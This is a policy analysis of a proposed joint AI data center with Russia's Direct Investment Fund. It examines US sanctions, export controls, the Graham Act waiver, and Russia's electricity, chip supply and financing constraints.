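In September, Witkoff and Kushner offered Russia postwar oil and aviation ventures to restart the peace talks, which resumed in November. But Russian officials had welcomed the offers as a way to keep Trump engaged, according to the Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times, and in Abu Dhabi they repeated their hardest demands. One official said they "were not in the market for this kind of thing". Moscow apparently expects any broad peace deal to ease sanctions and bring private companies back anyway. If so, the Americans were seeking concessions in exchange for something Russia expected to get without making any.

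The diesel deal tested whether doing business during the war builds trust. A prisoner exchange and new talks followed within about a month, and Dmitriev could fairly claim that the deal improved the mood. But Putin didn't drop his demand for the Donbas, and Russian forces struck Ukraine's power grid within days of the announcement. A single fuel deal that went badly is weak evidence, but nothing in it suggests that a data center would have changed Putin's position.

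The critics prefer sanctions, but years of them have not persuaded Putin to end the war either. Chalfant's *Uncommon bonds* (2025) reported that Secretary of State Rubio told senators in May 2025 that if Washington threatened sanctions, "the Russians will stop talking". Trump signed the Graham Act anyway in September 2026, and two months later the Russians were in Abu Dhabi. But Trump had meanwhile waived key penalties in the law, according to Business Today's *From diesel to data* (2026), so the Russians' presence there is only weak support for the senators' position, and the effect of the new sanctions at full strength is still unknown.

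By late November Washington was relying more on a different kind of pressure. Its envoys warned Moscow that terms might get worse once Democrats control Congress, according to UNITED24 Media's *Trump Envoys Tell Moscow Time Is Running Out for Ukraine Peace Deal*. The Ukrainian site Glavred reported that European leaders were ready to talk to Putin, but only after a ceasefire. It quoted one European official as saying the Americans were in a hurry and Putin was not.

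On this record, the critics have the better case about timing. Offers of business brought Russia into talks but produced no visible concessions on territory, the issue that keeps the war going. A data center would be an especially weak inducement, because it would take years to build and Putin could expect to get one after a settlement anyway. The two sides could still sign an agreement that took effect only after a ceasefire held, with chips arriving in stages and inspections before each delivery. Dmitriev, however, has asked to start before the war ends.

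## What US law forbids and what a president could permit

An American company that built a data center with Dmitriev's fund today would break several US rules. But each rule allows exceptions, and the president controls nearly all of those exceptions. The project could start without a new act of Congress, although Congress might get a chance to object, and a later president could withdraw the permission.

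### Blocking sanctions on Dmitriev, the RDIF and Sberbank

On 28 February 2022 the US Treasury imposed blocking sanctions on the RDIF and Dmitriev, and on 6 April it did the same to Sberbank. American banks and companies must freeze any property they hold that belongs to any of the three, and Americans need a license to pay, work for, sell to or sign a contract with them. The Treasury cited the fund's exposure to the US financial system, according to Report's *US imposes sanctions on Russia's Direct Investment Fund*.

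The legal basis for the sanctions is Executive Order 14024, which President Joe Biden signed in April 2021. He relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, among other laws, according to the Federal Register's *Blocking Property With Respect To Specified Harmful Foreign Activities* (2021). That act lets a president restrict dealings with foreigners after declaring a national emergency. According to Mondaq, the sanctions bind US citizens and green card holders anywhere in the world, companies formed in the United States and their foreign branches, and anyone in the country.

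The sanctions also cover companies that the listed parties own. Under a rule the Treasury published in 2014, a company is blocked if blocked persons together own half or more of it, even if the company isn't listed. If the RDIF held 30% of a data center company and Sberbank 20%, that company would be off limits to Americans. Cutting their combined stake to 49% would keep the company from being blocked, but an American shareholder would still need an agreement with the RDIF and have to share profits with it, and both are forbidden.

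*Sanctions List Search*, the database of the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), also lists the fund's management company under an older and milder order, issued in 2014, that restricts new loans to it and purchases of its new shares. Those limits add almost nothing while the company is blocked, but they could outlast the blocking because Congress protected the 2014 sanctions by law in 2017.

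The Trump administration reportedly made an exception in April 2025, when it briefly lifted the sanctions on Dmitriev so that he could visit Washington.

### Bans on investment and services

Executive Order 14071 would still apply to a data center built without the RDIF. The order, which Biden signed on the day the Treasury blocked Sberbank, bans new investment in Russia by Americans. The Treasury defines investment as committing money or other assets to earn a return, which plainly covers buying land and building a server hall, whoever the partner is.

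The rental is a closer case, because the Treasury doesn't treat an ordinary purchase of goods or services as investment. An American company that only bought space and electricity from a Russian landlord might argue that it was a customer. That argument would be weaker if the company also installed billions of dollars' worth of its own chips there.

The order also bars Americans from approving, financing or guaranteeing a foreign company's deal if they could not legally do the deal themselves. An American cloud company couldn't give the project to its Dubai subsidiary if managers in Seattle had to approve it.

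The Treasury can use the same order to ban whole categories of services. Mondaq lists accounting, management consulting, quantum computing, architecture and engineering among the banned categories. In June 2024 the Treasury added IT consultancy and design, along with support and cloud services for the software that companies use to run their business or to design and manufacture products. The bans cover designing a computer system for a Russian customer, but they don't clearly cover renting out raw computing power for AI. They exempt services to companies in Russia that Americans own or control. This exemption would help an American tenant with its own Russian subsidiary, but not a company that the RDIF half owns.

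### Export controls on AI chips

A Treasury license would not cover the chips, because the Commerce Department controls their export. Since February 2022, the department has required a license to send Russia anything on its main control list, which includes AI chips. It refuses most applications, with narrow exceptions for purposes such as flight safety and humanitarian needs.

The controls still apply after a chip's first sale. They cover American goods wherever they are and certain foreign-made ones, according to Mondaq. Nvidia has its chips made in Taiwan, but it needs US permission to send them to Russia, and so does a dealer in Dubai who bought them legally. Since March 2024 Commerce has also required a license for any item under its rules sent to a person blocked under the 2021 order, so even an ordinary office computer for the RDIF needs one.

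Smugglers already bring some American chips into Russia, but smuggling is a poor way to supply a publicly announced building that needs a hundred thousand of them.

### Secondary sanctions on foreign banks

Since December 2023 the Treasury has been able to penalize foreign banks that handle significant transactions for Russia's "military-industrial base". In June 2024 it widened the term to include everyone blocked under the 2021 order, including the RDIF and Sberbank. A foreign bank could therefore be penalized for handling a significant transaction for either of them, even for a civilian data center. The Treasury can cut the bank off from its accounts at American banks, which it needs to move dollars, or add it to the blocked list.

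The Treasury puts the warning "Secondary sanctions risk" in individual sanctions list entries, as in OFAC's June notice, *Cuba Designation; Russia-related Designations Removals and Designation Update* (2026). The Treasury decides case by case which transactions are significant, so a cautious bank in Shanghai has to guess which ones will count and may find it easier to refuse them.

### The Graham Act

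The sanctions described so far began as executive decisions, which a president could have reversed without Congress. Congress tried to change that with the Lindsey O. Graham Sanctioning Russia and Iran Act. According to the Kyiv Independent's *Trump signs sweeping Russia sanctions bill into law* (2026), the Senate passed it by 86 votes to 11 and the House by 262 to 159, and Trump signed it on 18 September 2026.

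The clause that matters most to Dmitriev provides that sanctions imposed by executive order over Russia's harmful foreign activities "shall remain in effect", including those on every person already listed. That covers Dmitriev, the RDIF, Sberbank and the investment ban. The clause is in the text that the bill's sponsors submitted to the Senate on 29 July, printed in the Congressional Record (2026). The Legal 500's *Graham Act Codifies Russia Sanctions, But Presidential Waiver Defers Most Risk* (2026), a legal analysis of the final Act, concludes that this provision limits the president's ability to revoke those orders on his own. The clause doesn't affect export controls, which rest on a different law.

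The rest of the Act mostly orders the president to do new things within 30 days:

- Sanction Sberbank, VTB and Gazprombank, and foreign banks that do significant business with them. The three Russian banks were already on the blocked list, as ComplexDiscovery's *Senate Passes Graham Sanctions Act Shifting Russia Pressure from Policy to Statute* (2026) points out.
- Block companies that the Russian government controls or that are otherwise affiliated with it.
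- Enforce a ban on new American investment in Russia, in nearly the same words as the 2022 order.
- Stop American banks from processing transfers to or from the Russian state, unless a license covers the underlying deal.
- Impose tariffs of up to 500% on Russian goods, and of up to 100% on goods from the biggest buyers of Russian oil and gas. CBS News' *Trump signs Russia sanctions bill championed by Lindsey Graham* (2026) reported that China and India would feel these most.

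The Act's item on state companies would make the most difference to a nuclear-powered data center, because it would require the president to block Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear corporation. The Treasury has sanctioned Rosatom's chief executive but has not blocked the corporation itself.

The president can waive any of the Act's sanctions, restrictions or tariffs by certifying to Congress in writing that the waiver is in the national interest and sending a report that explains why. Congress doesn't vote on the waiver. The July text also preserves the Treasury's authority to extend its general licenses and issue new ones. So the Act would still let the Treasury license a project with the RDIF, even if it stops a president from lifting the sanctions on the fund.

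Ending a sanction permanently is harder. The president must certify that Russia has stopped fighting and signed a peace agreement that Ukraine accepts. Congress then has 30 days, or 60 in late summer, to pass a resolution against the move. The resolution needs three-fifths of the Senate, and the president could veto it. The Russia provisions expire in 2031. An earlier draft, the U.S. Senate's *Lindsey O. Graham Sanctioning Russia Act of 2026* (2026), did not contain this limit.

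### What Trump waived in October

Trump used the waiver four weeks after signing the law. He signed Executive Order 14436 on 16 October, two days before the new measures were due to start. The White House (2026) published it as an order "implementing" the Act, which is somewhat misleading, because the order set the tariffs at their maximum and immediately suspended them. "I am hereby waiving the application of such sanctions, restrictions, and duties," Trump wrote, as quoted in Sputnik's *Trump Orders That Certain Measures Stipulated by Russia Sanctions Act Not Be* (2026).

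The waiver covers the Act's measures on Russian banks, state companies, money transfers, investment, energy and uranium, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Trump Administration Waives New Russia Sanctions And Tariffs Under Graham Act* (2026). It lasts until the president or the secretary of state decides further action is needed, according to PortNews' *Trump waives new US Russia sanctions, delaying shadow-fleet vessel review* (2026).

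None of this made a data center legal. The order expressly left the older sanctions unchanged, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. An American who wanted to build with the RDIF faced the same blocking sanctions and investment ban after the waiver as before the Act. Cassidy Levy Kent's *Trump Administration Waives Graham Act Sanctions And Tariffs Targeting Russia* (2026) also warns companies that existing sanctions still apply.

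It is less clear whether Trump also freed himself to lift the older sanctions. *Trump signs order waiving Graham Act sanctions on Russia*, a news report reposted by the Argentine site Formosa Deportiva, says he waived both the clause that kept them in place and the section that tied their end to a peace agreement. If so, he could take the RDIF off the list immediately. But the Legal 500's November analysis still lists the clause as a limit on presidential power and doesn't mention a waiver.

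The dispute is over the wording of the waiver section, which covers sanctions provisions "with respect to a foreign person", restrictions with respect to a person, and duties. Government lawyers could argue that an instruction to keep old sanctions falls into one of these categories. Opponents could answer that Congress is unlikely to have protected the sanctions in one section and let the president remove that protection in another. The government's reading seems slightly better on the text alone, but a bank would probably want a court ruling before relying on that reading to lend money.

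Raufoglu (2026) reports in *Trump Waives Graham Act Sanctions On Russia Before They Take Effect* that the administration has given Congress the certification but has not given a detailed public justification. A White House spokesperson said enforcing the sanctions now would impede the peace talks and that the president could still use his powers under the Act at any time.

### A 100-megawatt example

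Suppose an American company and the RDIF each take half of a new Russian company, which then builds a 100-megawatt data center with American chips. Americans would have to treat the company as blocked from the day it was registered, because the RDIF would own half of it. Each step of the project would need permission.

| Step | What blocks it now | What would free it |
|---|---|---|
| Equity | Blocking sanctions on the RDIF and the joint company; the investment ban; the 2014 limits on new shares and loans | A Treasury license that names the fund and the joint company and allows the investment |
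| Chips | Export controls on AI chips for Russia, and on all controlled goods for blocked persons | A Commerce license, plus Treasury permission to deal with the owner |
| Construction services | The ban on architecture and engineering services; blocking sanctions on the customer | A Treasury license |
| Cloud software | The 2024 ban on IT design and some cloud services; Commerce controls on business and design software | A Treasury license, plus a Commerce license for any software sent to Russia |
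| Payments | Blocking sanctions on the RDIF, Sberbank, VTB and Gazprombank | A Treasury license that names the banks, or an unsanctioned bank once the Treasury has licensed the project |
| Power from Rosatom | No outright ban on buying it, but Rosatom's chief executive is blocked, and so are the biggest Russian banks | A Treasury license modeled on those for civil nuclear projects |

Power is the easiest item to permit. If another Rosatom manager signed the contract and an unsanctioned bank received the payment, buying electricity from an existing plant might need no permission beyond the project's license. Paying for a new reactor would require further permission because Executive Order 14066 has banned American investment in Russia's energy sector since March 2022.

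Chips are the hardest part to permit because they need a license from the Commerce Department as well as one from the Treasury. With only the Treasury license, the partners would have a data center without chips.

If an unsanctioned private Russian investor replaced the RDIF, blocking sanctions would no longer apply to the equity or the customer, but the investment ban and the chip controls would remain. Taking Dmitriev and his fund off the sanctions list wouldn't by itself make the data center legal.

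Building in the United States instead would avoid the investment ban and the controls on exports to Russia, but an American bank would have to freeze the RDIF's money when it arrived. Americans would also need a license to develop a model jointly with the RDIF or Sberbank.

An American president can't exempt European suppliers from EU sanctions. Data centers need transformers, switchgear and cooling equipment, and two likely suppliers are Siemens Energy of Germany and Schneider Electric of France. Since March 2022 the European Union has barred its companies from joining projects that the RDIF co-finances, and in July 2025 it banned nearly all dealings with the fund. The partners could buy most of this equipment in China instead, so EU law would complicate the project but not stop it.

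### If the partner is Chinese

A Chinese company that brought Chinese chips would face far fewer American rules. The investment and services bans don't apply to it as long as it keeps dollars, American staff and American parts out of the project.

The Chinese company would still run a risk through its bank, which could lose its dollar accounts for paying the RDIF or Sberbank. The Treasury could also sanction the company itself for materially supporting a blocked fund or for working in certain sectors of the Russian economy. Mondaq's list of those sectors includes technology, electronics and construction, and a data center involves all three. The Graham Act would also require sanctions on foreigners who knowingly supply Russia's defense industry, including with processors and other items on a high-priority list, but Trump has waived that requirement.

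American law may also apply to Chinese chips. Washington claims control over chips bound for Russia that foreign factories made with American technology, and Chinese chipmakers still use a lot of American equipment. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned that Huawei had probably developed or made its Ascend AI chips in breach of US export rules, and that using them could bring penalties. The department can't easily inspect a data center in Siberia, but it can blacklist the company that owns it, which would hurt a Chinese firm that still buys American goods.

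The Chinese company would need confidence that Washington wouldn't punish it or its bank, but it wouldn't need an American license for most of this. A general license for Americans would help, because the Treasury doesn't normally punish foreigners for transactions that it allows Americans to make. Washington could also choose not to enforce the rules, but a private hint of this wouldn't protect anyone after the next election.

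If the Chinese company used American chips, it would still face all of those problems and would also need a Commerce license to move the chips to Russia, even if it had bought them legally. The administration was trying to keep these chips from China, so it would be odd for it to let China send them to Russia.

### How far a president can go alone

The Treasury usually makes exceptions to sanctions by issuing licenses. A specific license goes to one applicant, and the Treasury normally doesn't publish it. Anyone who meets the terms of a general license, like the one for diesel, can use it without applying. Mondaq counted more than 75 active general licenses under the main Russia program in November 2025, so exceptions to these sanctions are routine.

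Several of them could serve as models for a data center:

- **Paks II.** General License 132, issued on 21 November 2025, covers a single project, a nuclear plant that Rosatom is building in Hungary, along with certain blocked parties involved in it. A license for a data center could name the site, the RDIF and the banks in the same way.
- **Sakhalin-2.** This license allows certain services for an oil and gas project inside Russia, so the location alone is not an obstacle.
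- **Civil nuclear energy.** General License 115 allows dealings with Gazprombank and other blocked parties. By June 2026 its title referred only to "existing" civil nuclear projects, OFAC's notice shows, so it probably wouldn't cover a new reactor for a data center.
- **Lukoil's foreign assets.** General License 131 let companies negotiate for these and sign contracts that would take effect only with later approval.

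The Lukoil license is the most useful guide to what might come first. An American company can listen to Dmitriev's proposals, but it can't sign a contract with the RDIF without permission, and signing even a memorandum would be rash. A company partnering with the RDIF would therefore need at least a preliminary license before it signed, which reverses steps 3 and 4 of the five-step scale. The lack of a public license doesn't prove that nobody has applied, since a company could hold an unpublished one. But a published Treasury general license for data center negotiations would be much better evidence than anything Dmitriev has said.

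The president can tell the Commerce Department to change its policy on chip exports. In December 2025, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China, which Washington had previously prevented. He didn't need a vote in Congress. Doing the same for Russia would be a bigger step politically, but the legal route is much the same.

A president would have to involve Congress in only a few cases. A new waiver under the Graham Act requires a certification and a report. Permanently ending the sanctions that the act protects requires the certification on peace and the waiting period, unless Trump's waiver has already removed those conditions. The 2017 law gives Congress a similar review before a president ends the 2014 sanctions, which still apply to the RDIF's management company.

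The 2017 law also requires a review of any licensing action that significantly alters US foreign policy toward Russia. The administration would probably argue that one data center doesn't do that, but the argument would be strained because the project would be a wartime joint venture with Putin's investment fund.

Congress could try to stop a licensed project by passing a new law, but Trump could veto it, and overriding him takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. The Graham Act got 262 votes in the House, 19 short of two-thirds of those voting. The Democrats' gains in November strengthen the opposition but leave the party far short of two-thirds of the Senate.

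A president could legalize the whole project with a Treasury license and a Commerce license, but he couldn't make the permission last. The Treasury can amend or revoke a license at any time, and it often issues them for short periods. It replaced the Sakhalin-2 license twice in the year to June 2026. The Legal 500 notes that this administration or a later one could reactivate the Graham Act's measures at any time before 2031.

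Only Congress could offer investors more security, by repealing or amending the sanctions laws, but a later president could still declare a new emergency. If Dmitriev's estimate of two to three years is right, a joint data center would open between November 2028 and November 2029. Trump's term ends on 20 January 2029, so the center would quite possibly open under a president who had not agreed to it.

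## Whether Russia has the power, the chips and the money

If both governments issued every license a joint project needs, Russia could probably power a 100-megawatt data center in the right region within Dmitriev's two to three years. It could not supply the chips, and it would struggle to pay for them. The low price of Russian power, which Dmitriev mentions most often, would make little difference to the total cost.

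### What electricity costs

Electricity prices are hard to compare because some figures cover only wholesale power, while others add grid charges, the supplier's margin and taxes. The Russian figures below come from Kommersant, including a wholesale forecast in its *Одноставочная цена на электроэнергию к 2042 году вырастет при любом спросе*, and from GlobalPetrolPrices' *Russia electricity prices*. The American figure is from the US Energy Information Administration's *Electricity Monthly Update* (2026), and the Chinese one is from KM.RU's *Китай с 1 января полностью остановил закупку электроэнергии из России* (2026). Rubles are converted at about 82.5 to the dollar, the October 2026 rate.

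| Country | Cents per kilowatt-hour | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | about 4.9 | Wholesale power in 2026, before grid charges |
| Russia | 7.8 | Average final price in 2024 |
| Russia | 10.7 | Business price in June 2025, with grid charges and taxes |
| United States | 9.6 | Average for industry, August 2026 |
| China | about 5 | Domestic price that Russian exports had to beat, January 2026 |
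| Saudi Arabia | 4.8 | Long-standing tariff for industry |

An ordinary Russian business thus pays about as much as an American factory, but large Russian users pay less. Small firms pay 56% more than large ones, according to GlobalPetrolPrices. A data center that sat next to a power station and paid little more than the wholesale price could save up to 4.7 cents against the American average. But the head of the telecom company Rostelecom has had to ask for data centers to be allowed into the wholesale market, according to CNews' *Энергопотребление российских ЦОДов вырастет в 2,5 раза за 5 лет* (2025). An American company could also pay less than the American average. In North Dakota, the average for all customers, including households, is 8.9 cents.

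Russian power can be cheap, but Dmitriev was probably wrong to call it the world's cheapest when he offered it to China for AI. China's state grid company has a contract to buy surplus electricity from Russia's Far East until 2037. KM.RU reported that on 1 January 2026, four months before Dmitriev's offer, the company stopped taking even the minimum amount because the Russian price had risen above China's own.

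This episode makes Russian electricity look a little less competitive than it is. The export price included the cost of transmission to the border and a trader's margin, which a data center in Russia could avoid, and wholesale prices in the Far East had jumped 42% in a year. Factories in many parts of China also pay much more than 5 cents. The International Energy Agency's *Affordability and competitiveness take centre stage* estimates that heavy industry in the European Union paid about twice the American price in 2025 and about 50% more than the Chinese price. That would put Chinese prices roughly a third above American ones. An analyst at the Russian consultancy Eiler told Kommersant that Chinese industrial prices were among the lowest in the world after Russia's.

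Putin has ordered the government to keep Russian electricity prices 20% below China's, according to Kommersant's sources. That will be difficult because Russia plans to build 88.5 gigawatts of new power stations by 2042 and modernize another 66.4. Together with the grids, this would cost about 57 trillion rubles, or $690 billion. The energy ministry estimates that the average final price could double to 12.8 rubles under current financing rules.

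Electricity prices are already rising. The average day-ahead price rose 17.5% in European Russia and the Urals in 2025 and 25.3% in Siberia, Kommersant reported. The national transmission grid charge rose 16% in 2026. The aluminum company Rusal has joined the steelmaker Evraz in asking for a five-year halt to reforms that would raise prices further, according to www1.ru's *EVRAZ and Rusal Ask the Government to Freeze Electricity Tariffs* (2026). In parts of Russia, gas is no longer cheaper than in the United States. Wholesale gas near Moscow costs about $103 per thousand cubic meters, while American industry pays $80 to $95, Focus reported. Gas "locked" in a remote field would be cheaper, but somebody would have to build a power station there.

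### Where there is power to spare

Russia as a whole has plenty of generating capacity. Its power stations can produce 271 gigawatts, and demand in 2025 peaked at 166, according to Kommersant. Not all of that margin is usable, since some plants are old, some need repair and rivers run low. Demand also fell 1.1% in 2025 and another 0.2% in the first nine months of 2026, with a drop of 3.2% in the Urals, according to Vedomosti's *Эксперты ожидают роста потребления электроэнергии в России в 2027 году* (2026).

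About three-quarters of Russia's data centers are in and around Moscow, where one official forecasts a power shortage of up to 4 gigawatts. CNews reported that grid companies there began refusing new data centers in 2026 because large customers had reserved the remaining capacity through 2028. Mikhail Oseevsky, the head of Rostelecom, says that Russia's biggest cities no longer have 50 megawatts available for a single site. He expects future data centers to draw 10 to 15 megawatts each and to be spread across the country, according to CNews.

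That is a problem for anyone who wants to build a large data center. Sberbank's Herman Gref has said the bank needs one of at least 200 megawatts, and ideally 300 to 400, according to Computer Weekly's *In conflict*. T-Bank, another large Russian bank, was struggling to find sites for two 50-megawatt data centers. If Sberbank can't easily find a site, a foreign partner would need to ask Dmitriev where a joint data center could go.

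The digital ministry says the Urals and Eastern Siberia have surplus power, Kommersant reported. The Urals look like the safer choice because demand there is falling. The evidence on Siberia is conflicting. Cloud X is planning a 154-megawatt data center in the Irkutsk region, near the big dams. But forecasts show shortages in parts of Siberia, the Far East and the south, and the national grid plan allows for limiting data centers' consumption in Siberia to cover a shortfall, Kommersant reported in 2025. Training can pause for an hour if the grid is short, but customers using a finished model would notice an interruption immediately.

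Estimates of the wait for a grid connection range from one to three years. In February 2026, Stanislav Mirin of the consultancy iKS-Consulting put it at one to two years. In 2025, Yandex's head of AI development, Alexander Kraynov, complained that a big data center would wait a year and then get less power than it needed, Vedomosti reported. Officials and companies have discussed special energy zones, where grid companies would have to meet deadlines and charge a single transmission tariff, but the draft AI law did not include such zones.

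Russia can connect large users quickly when they locate where power is available. In the first nine months of 2026, it connected 1,055 megawatts of new data centers and cryptocurrency mines to the grid, according to Kommersant's *Мощность ЦОД и объектов майнинга в России выросла в 2026 году* (2026). Commercial data center operators expected to add only about 100 to 120 megawatts in the whole year, so miners probably account for much of the rest. A mine needs little more than a shed, a transformer and an internet connection, which makes it a poor model for an AI data center. Still, these connections show that 100 megawatts isn't an unreasonable request.

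Even the three-year wait might appeal to an American company compared with the wait in northern Virginia, which has more data centers than anywhere else in the world. The local utility there warned in 2024 that large new ones could wait up to seven years for power. But Virginia is the extreme case, and companies in a hurry have been going to places like Texas and installing their own gas turbines.

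### Nuclear power, existing and planned

The nuclear power that Dmitriev and Putin want for data centers could come from an existing plant or a new small one, on very different timetables.

Existing nuclear plants are the realistic option. A standard large Russian reactor produces at least 1,000 megawatts around the clock, so a 100-megawatt data center would use at most a tenth of its output. Rosatom already has a data center of about 48 megawatts beside its Kalinin plant, northwest of Moscow. Sberbank built one in Balakovo, a town on the Volga with four large reactors. The Kola plant near Murmansk has long been able to generate more power than its transmission lines can carry. Elsewhere, other customers usually already buy a reactor's output, so other power stations would have to replace whatever the data center used.

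Small modular reactors appeal to data center companies because they could be built where there is no strong grid. Rosatom has more experience with them than almost any other company, but its projects are small, remote or unfinished. The dates here are Rosatom's targets as of 2025, and nuclear projects often run late.

| Project | Electric power | Timetable | Usable by November 2029? |
|---|---|---|---|
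| *Akademik Lomonosov*, a floating plant at the Arctic port of Pevek | 70 megawatts | Operating since 2020 | No, it supplies the town and nearby mines |
| Land-based plant at Ust-Kuyga, Yakutia | 55 megawatts in the first unit | Start planned for 2028 | Unlikely, since a gold mine needs the power |
| Floating plants for the Baimskaya copper mine, Chukotka | About 100 megawatts each | First ones due in the late 2020s | No, the mine has claimed them |
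| Shelf-M, a microreactor in Chukotka | 10 megawatts | Around 2030 | No |
| Reactors designed for data centers | 5 to 50 megawatts | No date | No |

Only the last of these is meant for data centers. RIA Novosti reported in June 2026 that Rosatom and the Moscow nuclear university MEPhI were working on the design. According to vpk.name, MEPhI vice-rector Valery Romanyuk said it could take several years to get from research to a first working unit, and that Russia would also have to write new regulations. Oseevsky is optimistic about reactors too, but he expects data centers to use gas first.

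A new reactor would therefore take too long for Dmitriev's timeline of two to three years, but a data center attached to an existing plant could be ready in time if the plant has spare output and construction starts soon.

### What cheap power is worth

A 100-megawatt site running at full load uses 876 million kilowatt-hours a year, so cutting the price of electricity by one cent per kilowatt-hour saves $8.76 million a year. That is small compared with the cost of the chips.

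Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, told investors in August 2025 that a one-gigawatt AI data center cost $50 billion to $60 billion, including about $35 billion for Nvidia's equipment. At that rate, a 100-megawatt center would need $3.5 billion of Nvidia equipment, or 100,000 chips at $35,000 each. Companies commonly assume that the chips will last five or six years. Spread over five years, the equipment would cost $700 million a year.

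| Saving on electricity | Worth per year | Share of yearly chip cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cent | $8.8 million | 1.3% |
| 4.7 cents, the best Russian case | $41 million | 6% |
| 9.6 cents, free power instead of the American average | $84 million | 12% |

Even if Russia gave the electricity away, the saving would cover only an eighth of the cost of the chips. Chip prices have changed since Huang spoke, but if they halved, the saving in the best Russian case would still offset just 12% of that cost. A company could easily lose that much to insurance, a slightly worse deal with its chip supplier or a few weeks of delay.

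Russia's cold climate helps a little by reducing the electricity needed for cooling. Engineers measure a data center's overhead by dividing all the electricity it uses by the electricity that reaches the computers, so a perfect score is 1. Kommersant reported that Russia's National Rating Agency expects new Russian sites to score between 1.1 and 1.3. At 1.1, a 100-megawatt connection leaves 91 megawatts for computing, and at 1.3 it leaves 77. But much of that difference comes from design. Google reports an average of about 1.09 across its data centers, many of which are in warm places.

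Getting power sooner is worth far more than getting it cheaper. If $3.5 billion of chips sit in a warehouse for a month, they lose a month of useful life, worth about $58 million. That is more than the most a company could save on electricity in Russia in a year. If a Russian site could switch the chips on a year before any alternative, that year would be worth as much as 17 years of those savings. A careful company would wait to buy the chips until it had power, but it would still lose a year of sales in a market where rivals release new models every few weeks.

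Konstantin Stepanov, a director at RTK-TsOD, Russia's largest data center operator, similarly told Kommersant that the main question today is whether power is physically available and how soon. Dmitriev's pitch would be stronger if he named a site with 100 megawatts ready by a certain date, even at an ordinary price.

Savings on power matter more when the chips cost less. An owner of second-hand chips worth $500 million would write off $100 million a year, and the largest saving on Russian power would cover 41% of that. Cryptocurrency miners moved to Siberia for a similar reason. A partner with older equipment might find Russia worthwhile, but such a data center would not showcase the leadership of three AI powers.

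### The chips Russia has

Before October 2026, Russia's best-known AI computers were three supercomputers at Yandex and two at Sberbank. Yandex's most powerful, Chervonenkis, ranked 101st in the world on the Top500 list, and Sberbank's Christofari Neo ranked 167th, according to a Reuters report carried in KSL's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions*. Both run on Nvidia's A100 chip, which dates from 2020. UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes have set back the development of AI in Russia* (2026) reported that Chervonenkis once ranked 19th. It dropped because others kept building supercomputers and Yandex could not easily buy newer chips.

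The ranking overstates Russia's position, because many of the big AI companies never enter their largest machines. Chervonenkis has about 1,600 AI chips and Christofari Neo about 800. The 100-megawatt site in the example would have 100,000 much faster chips.

Russia has a tiny share of the world's AI computing power. According to the research group Epoch AI, in May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI computing clusters and China had 15%, leaving about a tenth for everyone else. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world's AI computing capacity at the equivalent of 17.1 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. According to Trend's Slovak report *Putin nariadil návrat k písacím strojom*, Russia's Sberbank managed to get only about 9,000 graphics processors, the type of chip used for AI, in the three years after the 2022 invasion. If all of them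 were H100s, they would make up about 0.05% of the world total.

One estimate suggests that Russia has more chips. The National Rating Agency estimates that AI used 2.6 billion kilowatt-hours in Russian data centers in 2025. That is an average of almost 300 megawatts, enough to power a few hundred thousand modern chips. Russia probably has far fewer, so the agency may be counting a lot of ordinary servers that do some AI work. But companies that buy chips through intermediaries don't publish their purchases, so Russia could have many more than are publicly known.

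Russia is less far behind in total data center capacity than in AI capacity alone. Notizie.it's *Droni ucraini colpiscono data center russi* puts Russia's total at 1.8 gigawatts, compared with 50.4 for the United States and 30.9 for China. Drone strikes in October 2026 damaged sites with about 11% of Russia's capacity.

### How Russia gets more chips

American law bars Nvidia from selling its AI chips to Russia, so Russian companies depend on middlemen in third countries, according to Hindustan Times' *Putin Wanted AI Supremacy*. Mikhail Klimarev, a Russian internet expert, told Reuters that a buyer has to find a seller who isn't afraid of sanctions, then pay a high price for indirect delivery. This can work for a few hundred chips at a time, but the buyer gets no warranty or official repairs, which matters when thousands of chips have to work together for months.

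Chinese chips are the obvious alternative. In May, Gref said he hoped to run GigaChat on them, according to Tom's Hardware's *While the U.S. flip-flops on chip sanctions*. But Chinese chipmakers can't yet meet demand at home, and Russian developers have built their models with CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips. Moving to another maker's chips means rewriting and retesting much of that work. Sberbank's Alexander Vedyakhin told Reuters in June that Nvidia's control of this software was an even bigger problem than the chip shortage.

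Russia can't make its own AI chips. Its main chip factories, Mikron and Angstrem, rely on old American and European machines they can't replace, and they mostly serve the defense industry, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nearly 90% of chips used in Russia come from China*. Russian engineers have designed some respectable processors, but Taiwan's TSMC made most of them until sanctions stopped it. Russia also makes only 15 to 20% of the engineering equipment in its data centers, such as cooling and power systems, Notizie.it reported.

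The foreign partner in a joint data center would therefore have to bring nearly all the computers, which would make its contribution much larger than Russia's. By Huang's figures, the chips are well over half the cost of the project, and electricity is a small part of the running costs.

### The building program

On 6 October 2026 Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin said that Russia was building 42 data centers, with more than 280 billion rubles of investment, Prime reported. He said regions with surplus electricity and nuclear or hydroelectric plants would have priority.

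The digital minister, Maksut Shadaev, said the 42 data centers were at different stages, from looking for finance to nearly complete, according to niasam.ru. The whole national program costs 280 billion rubles, or about $3.4 billion, an average of $81 million for each data center. That is slightly less than the cost of the chips for one 100-megawatt AI site. Most of the 42 must therefore be fairly small or intended for ordinary storage and cloud services, unless their owners plan to buy the computers separately.

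Data centre construction had slowed before the drone strikes. Russian operators opened 5,000 new racks (the cabinets that hold the computers) in 2025, down from 14,000 the year before, Realnoe Vremya reported. Operators blamed weak grids and worse conditions for businesses that need a lot of capital. The Moscow region will probably add 66 megawatts in 2026 instead of the planned 199, and St Petersburg about 15, according to Kurir's *PUTINOV VELIKI PLAN DOŽIVEO TEŽAK UDARAC*, a Serbian summary of reporting by The Moscow Times. The summary puts the national shortfall at up to 300 megawatts a year.

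### Why Russia wants foreign money

On 23 October the Bank of Russia left its key interest rate at 14%, according to 72news.ru's *Банк России сохранил ключевую ставку на уровне 14%* (2026). Commercial borrowers normally pay more than the key rate. The central bank expects the key rate to average 12.5 to 13.5% in 2027 and 9 to 10% in 2028. Analysts at VTB, a big state bank, think that forecast is too optimistic and don't expect the rate to drop below 10% until around 2029 or 2030, SIA reported. A peace settlement would help bring rates down, but Expert warned that they would still fall only gradually.

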